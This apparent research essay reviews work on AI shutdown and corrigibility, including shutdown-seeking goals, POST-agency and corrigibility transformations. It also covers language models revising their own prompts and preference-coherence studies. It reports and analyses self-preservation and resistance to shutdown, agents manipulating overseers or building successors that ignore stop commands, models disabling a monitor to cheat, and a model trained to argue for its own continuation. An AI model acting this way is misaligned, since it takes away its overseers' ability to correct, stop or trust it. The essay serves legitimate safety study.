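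These are strong objections to predictions about trained machines. They are weaker against the claim that survival is useful for most goals, because a paperclip maximiser would not care if it learned that its plan would hurt people.

### Compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes success more likely than some baseline, but a suitable baseline is hard to find. Suppose the baseline is doing nothing, and a job applicant will get the job only if he does nothing. He should clearly do nothing, but by this definition doing nothing doesn't promote his goal, because it can't be more likely to succeed than the baseline, which is the same action.

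Sharadin's solution is to compare actions in pairs, so that doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. He applies this mainly to resources. Having vast resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but someone who wants to buy a stick of gum does just as well with a dollar as with a million.

The same reasoning applies to survival. A machine that wants to deliver a parcel by noon does better to stay on until noon than to shut down at once. It might stay on for a few extra minutes to check the address, if it could still correct a mistake in time. After the deadline, it gains nothing by staying on because nothing it does can help. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible, however, has a reason to stay on as long as there is wire left.

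### Wanting to be switched off

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed requirements for a "corrigible" machine, roughly, one willing to accept correction. It should let its programmers alter it or switch it off, not manipulate them, and make sure any agents it creates are corrigible too. The last requirement matters because a machine could accept its own shutdown and still leave behind a successor that nobody could stop.

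In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when this means giving up something else they value. One difficulty is that an agent with complete preferences is neutral about shutdown only when it values a shorter and a longer life exactly equally, which is rare.

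In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal. They argue that developers could do this with reinforcement learning, and that this goal would avoid some of the dangerous drives that other goals produce. It would also act as a trip wire, because an agent that developed dangerous abilities would use them to switch itself off.

An agent like this may be safe but useless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a design by Martin and colleagues in which every state has a negative reward except being off, which has a reward of zero. Any work lowers the agent's total reward, so it shuts down immediately if it can. To get any work from it, people would have to control the shutdown button and press it only when the agent had finished a task. The agent might then try to manipulate them into pressing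 it early, as Soares and colleagues feared, or do so much damage that they had to press it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome the manipulation problem.

A stable agent need not want to survive. An agent might have the goal of shutting itself down, for example. If it started wanting to make paperclips, it would be less likely to shut down, so by its present values it should refuse to change. Its goal is therefore stable for as long as the agent lasts.

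But this agent has no reason to pass on its goal. If the fastest way to reach its button were to build a helper that ignored all commands to stop, it would build the helper and then switch off, leaving the helper running. The agent's designers could change the goal to "let me and everything I build shut down". The agent would then avoid building such a helper, but if it had already built one, it would have a reason to stay on until it had stopped the helper.

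### Lives of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes deliberately giving agents incomplete preferences, so that they prefer one life to another only when both are the same length. Such an agent might prefer a two-day life with more paperclips to one with fewer, but it would have no preference between any one-day life and any two-day life.

In his example, people want to switch off an agent that cares about paperclips. The agent can let them, or it can give up one paperclip for a better chance of living longer.

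| | Chance of a short life | Paperclips in a short life | Chance of a long life | Paperclips in a long life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. Thornley's agent considers short lives and long lives separately. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in each case, so it allows shutdown. It acts as though it were certain that it couldn't affect how long it will live.

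The proof assumes that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds between options if it has no preference among them. Thornley compares the agent to a customer offered a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours would not bribe the seller to bias the wheel. The proof covers only cases where the agent must give something up to resist shutdown.

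Thorstad objects that an agent that ignores how long it will live can miss out on rewards. In one game, an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it first presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button when that lets it collect more coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses it about half the time, however many coins it misses. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison. The tax dodger prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, but Thornley's agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one. This answer defends the agent's rationality, but the agent still collects fewer coins for its owner.

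An agent with this trait can have a reason to keep it. Suppose that, before making the choice in the table, the agent could turn itself into an ordinary maximiser. Its new self would resist shutdown and so make one fewer paperclip, whether its life was short or long. This is worse by the agent's present preferences, so it would refuse to change.

But the agent would not build the same trait into a helper. Suppose a helper will face the choice in the table, and nothing it does will affect how long the original agent lives. A helper that allows shutdown makes 1.2 paperclips on average, and one that resists makes 1.8. The original agent cares about paperclips and has no rule about the length of the helper's life, so it prefers the helper that resists. Thornley sets aside Soares and colleagues' requirement about new agents. Designers could extend his rule to the lives of all the agent's descendants,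 but they would have to define what counts as a descendant.

### Paying an agent to accept changes

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to alter almost any goal so that an agent will let authorised people change it or switch it off. In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request to reach a target. It can also take a detour to press a button that prevents such requests.

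The method first lets the agent refuse requests at no cost, so it no longer needs the button. It then scores each action by how well the action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all requests, and adds a small bonus if the agent in fact accepts them. The agent receives this score before the action takes effect, and cares about no later reward. With invented numbers and a bonus of 1, the scores might be:

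| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target and accept requests | 1 | 11 |
| Press the button first and refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first and accept requests | 8 | 9 |

The best action under the transformed goal is to go straight to the target and accept any request to shut down. Hudson trained agents in a small simulated world where the tile triggered a shutdown request 90 per cent of the time. Agents trained on the transformed goal accepted shutdown in about 90 per cent of runs, while agents trained in other ways did so in fewer than 10 per cent. Hudson also gave language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected cheating. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the models disabled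 the monitor in 1 per cent of attempts, down from 73 per cent. This shows that the models could follow such a goal when given it, but it does not show that they would choose to keep it.

Hudson calls a goal "interruptible" if it is corrigible and never makes the agent choose differently because an authorised person might stop it partway through an action. Hudson proves that every interruptible goal is non-consequentialist if, for every action, there is another whose chance of leading to an authorised change is greater than the amount by which the two actions' results otherwise differ. A goal is non-consequentialist in Hudson's sense if the agent cares only about its immediate reward, which depends on its situation and its action but not on what the action brings about.

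An agent that cares about the result of an action will usually care whether someone interrupts it, since an interruption changes the result. If the agent has enough actions to choose from, some will let it change the chance of interruption by accepting a slightly different result. The only way to remove this incentive is to stop rewarding results. Hudson's agents still use predictions about results, but they predict what would happen if they refused every request, which they don't do.

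Hudson's condition bears on the dispute about what counts as an outcome. If agents could care only about future states of the world, the condition would rule out every interruptible goal, because those goals include a score for the action itself.

The method is meant to let people make authorised changes to a transformed agent, so the agent is not supposed to be stable against them. But the basic method gives the agent a reason to build successors that refuse changes, because those successors will keep pursuing the original goal. Hudson's extended version lets the agent refuse changes to its successors as well as to itself, and scores its actions as if it refused them. It also imposes a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for building an agent that lacks the trait. Hudson proves that the trait then passes to every later generation.

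The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create agents without the trait. Hudson does not define these actions in general, but suggests that, for now, the list could include training a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible. Like the rule against building liars, such a list could miss indirect cases, such as publishing an algorithm that someone else uses.

### What later generations inherit

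Reflective stability doesn't favour wanting to survive for its own sake. A stable agent can have a goal that requires it to shut down, or one that doesn't depend on who pursues it. But an agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, usually has a reason to keep some agent with that goal active.

A willingness to be shut down is harder to preserve when agents build successors. A paperclip maximiser that resists shutdown so that it can make more paperclips has the same reason to build successors that resist. An agent that accepts shutdown has no such reason to build successors that accept it, unless its goal covers them. Suppose that each generation of accepting agents has a 10 per cent chance of building a successor that resists, and that resisting agents never build one that accepts. After 20 generations, the chance that the latest successor still accepts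 shutdown is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. This can happen without any agent changing its own values. People could prevent it by inspecting each successor before it runs, if they could tell whether it would resist.

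## What language models do when they can revise themselves

Developers train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on huge amounts of text and then train it further to act as an assistant. Whatever values it has come from that training, not from a utility function that someone wrote. Most models also receive a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before each conversation. A model that edits its system prompt can change how it behaves, but the effects of its training remain.

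### Rewriting the system prompt

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models revise their own system prompts, which started out empty. Each model could draft a new prompt, try it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopt the draft, reject it, or declare that no further change would help. If it adopted the draft, the process started again, usually for up to 20 rounds. In a third of the runs, the instructions set no goal and allowed the model to do nothing. In another third, the model was asked to make itself happier, and in the rest, to make itself better by whatever standard it chose. Each model had three runs under each instruction, 54 in total. The table gives the number of runs in which each model chose to stop.

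| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% |

How often a model stops revising its prompt is a poor measure of whether its values are stable, even though a prompt it leaves alone resembles a fixed point. GPT-5.1 always stopped when it had no goal and never stopped when it was trying to be happier, so stopping depended partly on the task. Models that kept revising often changed very little. In round 50 of a GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101 rounds, the model replaced "Adaptive" with "Dynamic" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering", and kept the same eight sections.

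Gemini-3 Pro showed something more like real instability. In one run it called itself the Weaver, then became the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead because it cannot grow. It then described a gardener's responsibilities as a burden and changed persona again. The same few personas came back every four or five rounds, much like Demski's cycle of people who judge acts by results, by character and by rules.

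Stroganov used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six models in the study, to identify the values in the first and last prompts of each run. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. Helpfulness did too, except for GPT-4o, which included it in only four. No model gave itself a value favouring deception, manipulation or seeking power. A search of all 134 prompts from the runs with no goal found no mention of acquiring resources or resisting shutdown.

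The three shared values were already in the first prompts the models adopted, so repeated revision did not produce them. They are also what one would expect from models that companies have trained to answer questions well. Both points weaken the case for seeing the curiosity as a sign of the will to think, as someone who agrees with Land might.

To see what the models valued before any revision, Stroganov asked five of them, leaving out Gemini-3 Pro because it was no longer available. A keyword count then compared their answers with their final prompts across 14 kinds of value, including care, safety and playfulness. Each model's final prompts overlapped more with its own answers than with the other models' answers, though the differences were small, between 3 and 17 percentage points. The models seem mostly to have written down values they already had.

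Stroganov's figures show no sign that different models' values overlapped more after revision than before, as they should if reflection pulled the models together. After revision, two different models shared an average of 48 per cent of the kinds of value that either mentioned. Before revision, a model typically mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 kinds, and two lists of 11 must share at least eight, an overlap of at least 57 per cent. This comparison is rough because each unrevised list combined six answers and some of the final prompts were very short.

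The models also differed on simplicity, which Ngo expects agents to favour when they systematise their values. Instructed to become happier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one attempt cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-5.1's prompts grew to between about 900 and 2,800 words under the same instruction.

Sonnet's eight words don't mention helpfulness, but Sonnet presumably remained helpful, because its training had not changed. In every run, the same trained model wrote and judged the drafts, so the experiment favoured whatever values training had already produced.

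The values in a prompt may also differ from those that guide behaviour. Stroganov had each model answer questions under an old prompt and under its replacement, using questions that the models had posed in the runs about becoming better. The model then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced it. Stroganov counted a verdict only if the model repeated it with the answers in reverse order. GPT-4o's changes made no reliable difference in any of 20 comparisons, although it had described them as major advances. GPT-5.1's new prompts did worse than the old ones in eight comparisons and better in three. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best results, with its new prompts doing better in seven of ten comparisons.

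GPT-4o kept mentioning accuracy and transparency through 100 revisions, but this is little evidence of how honest it was. The experiment did not test honesty directly, and its blind comparisons measured only which answer served the request better.

### Values that agents could edit

An experiment in which every model starts from an empty prompt can't show whether agents with opposed values would become more alike. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) came closer to testing this. Its agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and spent 15 sessions improving a computer program. At the start of each session, an agent read a short statement of values based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of what people care about. Agents given openness values, for example, were instructed to prefer bold changes, while those given conservation values were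 instructed to reuse proven approaches. One control group received no values, and another received irrelevant text.

In most runs the statement stayed fixed. In a further experiment, agents could edit their statements and carry the changes forward. The task came from a programming contest and involved drawing a polygon. These are the average final scores over ten runs:

| Starting statement | Fixed | Editable |
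|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

When agents could edit their statements, the gap between the highest and lowest average scores fell from about 60,000 to about 20,000, though the values themselves may not have become more alike. A preliminary reading of the edited statements found only that most had become highly specific to the task and that they tended to grow to several times their original length.

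The agents might have come to share values, or they might have added so much advice about polygons that the original lines had less effect. The second explanation fits the scores well, since the openness and conservation agents both moved towards the score of agents with no values. If the agents had been discovering which values worked best, the openness agents should not have done worse.

It is also doubtful that the agents held these values as final goals. Their instructions told them to choose changes that advanced the values, but the purpose of the work was to produce a high-scoring program. An agent that drops "reuse the proven approach" because it gets in the way of a high score may only be revising a means, as any agent does when it learns.

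Liang and colleagues could check whether the edited statements converged by asking readers who don't know the starting values to tell which statements began with openness and which with conservation. They did not test the statements on other tasks. Giving them to new agents with a different task would show whether any difference in behaviour remained.

### Do preferences become more coherent?

An agent can protect its values only if they are definite enough to protect. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such values by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. There were 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). They chose these numbers to make the following formula fit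 the answers as well as possible:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. The model should choose x half the time if the gap is zero, and about 84 per cent of the time if the gap equals the combined spread given by the square root.

The formula fitted larger models better. Circular preferences were rarer in larger models and made up less than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest ones. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

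Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's. Most models had similar political views. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, while models of all sizes moderately favoured other kinds of power.

Larger models also rated futures unfavourably when their strongest preferences had reversed, as goal preservation predicts. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show that models actively resist such changes. In practice, some models resist changes to their values and others do not.

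As models grew larger, their utilities became more alike, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this happens because models learn from overlapping text, though it would also happen if intelligence favoured certain values. One of their results supports the first explanation. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later closely followed hyperbolic discounting, which also fitted larger models better than smaller ones. People often discount this way, and models learn from what people write, but a reflective agent would have a reason to remove this kind of impatience, because it sets the agent against its later self.

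### Critics of the coherence result

A set of answers can fit a utility function without showing how a model would answer slightly different questions. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, examined this with a version of the small-improvement test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and asked models to choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. A model that would choose a clean river over a new museum, for example, should still choose the river if it becomes cleaner. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as any worse one.

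| Model, from smallest to largest | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size, since the largest model's preferences were less coherent than the mid-sized model's. All three models did better when given time to reason, which is some evidence that reasoning makes preferences more coherent, though they were reasoning about the choices they were given and not about which values to have.

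The test is strict, because a fall at any of six steps counts as a failure. If falls occurred independently, a model with a 14 per cent chance of a fall at each step would pass only about 40 per cent of the time. A model can also fail without having circular preferences. If it has a preferential gap between the river and the museum, it might choose either, and small changes in wording could change its choice.

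A model's choices also depend on the surrounding task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, sometimes asking the question on its own and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A model that would trade ten of one thing for one of another in one setting might trade 25, or only four, in a different setting.

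If such a model could fix its values permanently, the values it fixed might depend on what it was writing at the time, just as the hyperbolic discounter's depend on the day. More capable models did not seem less sensitive to the task. When the models ranked countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive and the small Llama-3.1-8B the least.

All five models also ranked poorer ("Global South") countries higher when writing a video script than when answering the question directly. It is hard to see why reflection would cause this shift, but models that learned from similar scripts could easily share it.

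Other work from 2026 suggests that a single ranking accounts for most of a model's choices, but that random error doesn't fully explain the exceptions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven newer models, and these correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. But the preferences did not act as incentives for behaviour. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examined the choices that a single ranking doesn't fit. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If it had one ranking and made random errors, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model in the study broke this rule too often for random error to explain.

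The results also depend on the subject. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which used choices between investments, models scored between 0.957 and 1 out of 1 for transitivity, but adding options could change their choices between the original ones. Models were less consistent on moral questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral dilemmas each, and only 36 of the 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking of principles. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 out of 12. Many of these models may therefore have no settled moral ranking for reflection to preserve.

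### Training a model to want to continue

Developers can also produce a trait directly, without the model reflecting. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) did this with self-preservation in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 1,362 answers to 454 questions. Another model had written the answers under instructions that treated continued operation as a central value. In one example, the assistant is asked whether it wants to keep answering questions in future, and it says it does because stopping would lose the history it has built up with the user.

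They then tested the model in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats. A second model played the user for up to eight turns, and the transcripts were scored from 1 for no self-protection to 10 for persistent, strategic resistance. In one conversation that scored 8, the trained model worked on a university help desk that was moving to a new account system. The user kept asking for a short note about an incident, but the model recommended keeping itself available during the move because of what it had learned about the problems.

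Training on answers with the most explicit first-person reasons for continuing had the strongest effect. Answers that gave only practical reasons, such as the cost of switching systems, had a weaker one. The model didn't have to work out, as Omohundro's chess robot does, that it can't pursue its goals once someone switches it off. Training on a few hundred questions was enough to make it argue for its survival, so similar talk from another model is weak evidence that reflection produced it. The help-desk model only argued for itself, and didn't refuse instructions or deceive anyone.

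Training can also undo an improvement in a model's behaviour. Other researchers had trained a larger Qwen model on about 10,000 answers written from a philosophy of impermanence. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour from more than 40 per cent to about 10 per cent in scenarios that tempt a model to let someone die or leak information for its own ends. When de la Fuente and Conmy continued training the model on ordinary, unrelated questions, it lost as much as 88 per cent of the improvement. A version that had first been trained on documents about the philosophy lost at most 39 per cent. The models had no control over the later training, so whether they would have chosen to keep what they had learned made no difference.

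### Separating reflection from training

Today's models learn from much the same text and receive similar training as assistants, so agreement between them is weak evidence that reflection itself favours particular values. A better experiment would combine the methods of these studies. Researchers could train copies of a model to have clearly different values, then let each copy revise both its prompt and the examples used in its next round of training. A control group would make just as many edits for an unrelated purpose, such as improving grammar. The researchers would compare the copies' behaviour and stated values before and after.

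| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Each copy keeps the values it started with | Reflection leaves values alone |
| All copies return to the values the model had before it was copied | The original training pulls them back |
| Copies of models that learned from very different text all move towards the same values, and the control group does not | Reflection favours those values |

The experiment needs to compare models that learned from different text. Otherwise, a return to values learned from shared training text would look the same as an effect of reflection. The experiment could also test the prediction in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* that self-modifying machines drift towards keeping their options open.

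Developers have released stronger models since most of these tests, and models with better foresight could produce different results. An agent that wants to keep its values must be able to tell what an edit will do to them. Stroganov's models were bad at predicting the effects of edits. They wrote 631 notes explaining their decisions in the runs about becoming better, and never considered in them that an apparent improvement in a single test conversation might be due to chance. In this respect they resemble Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agents, which can lose a goal because they don't foresee the effects of changing themselves. A stronger model might protect its values more effectively, or notice reasons to change them that these models missed.
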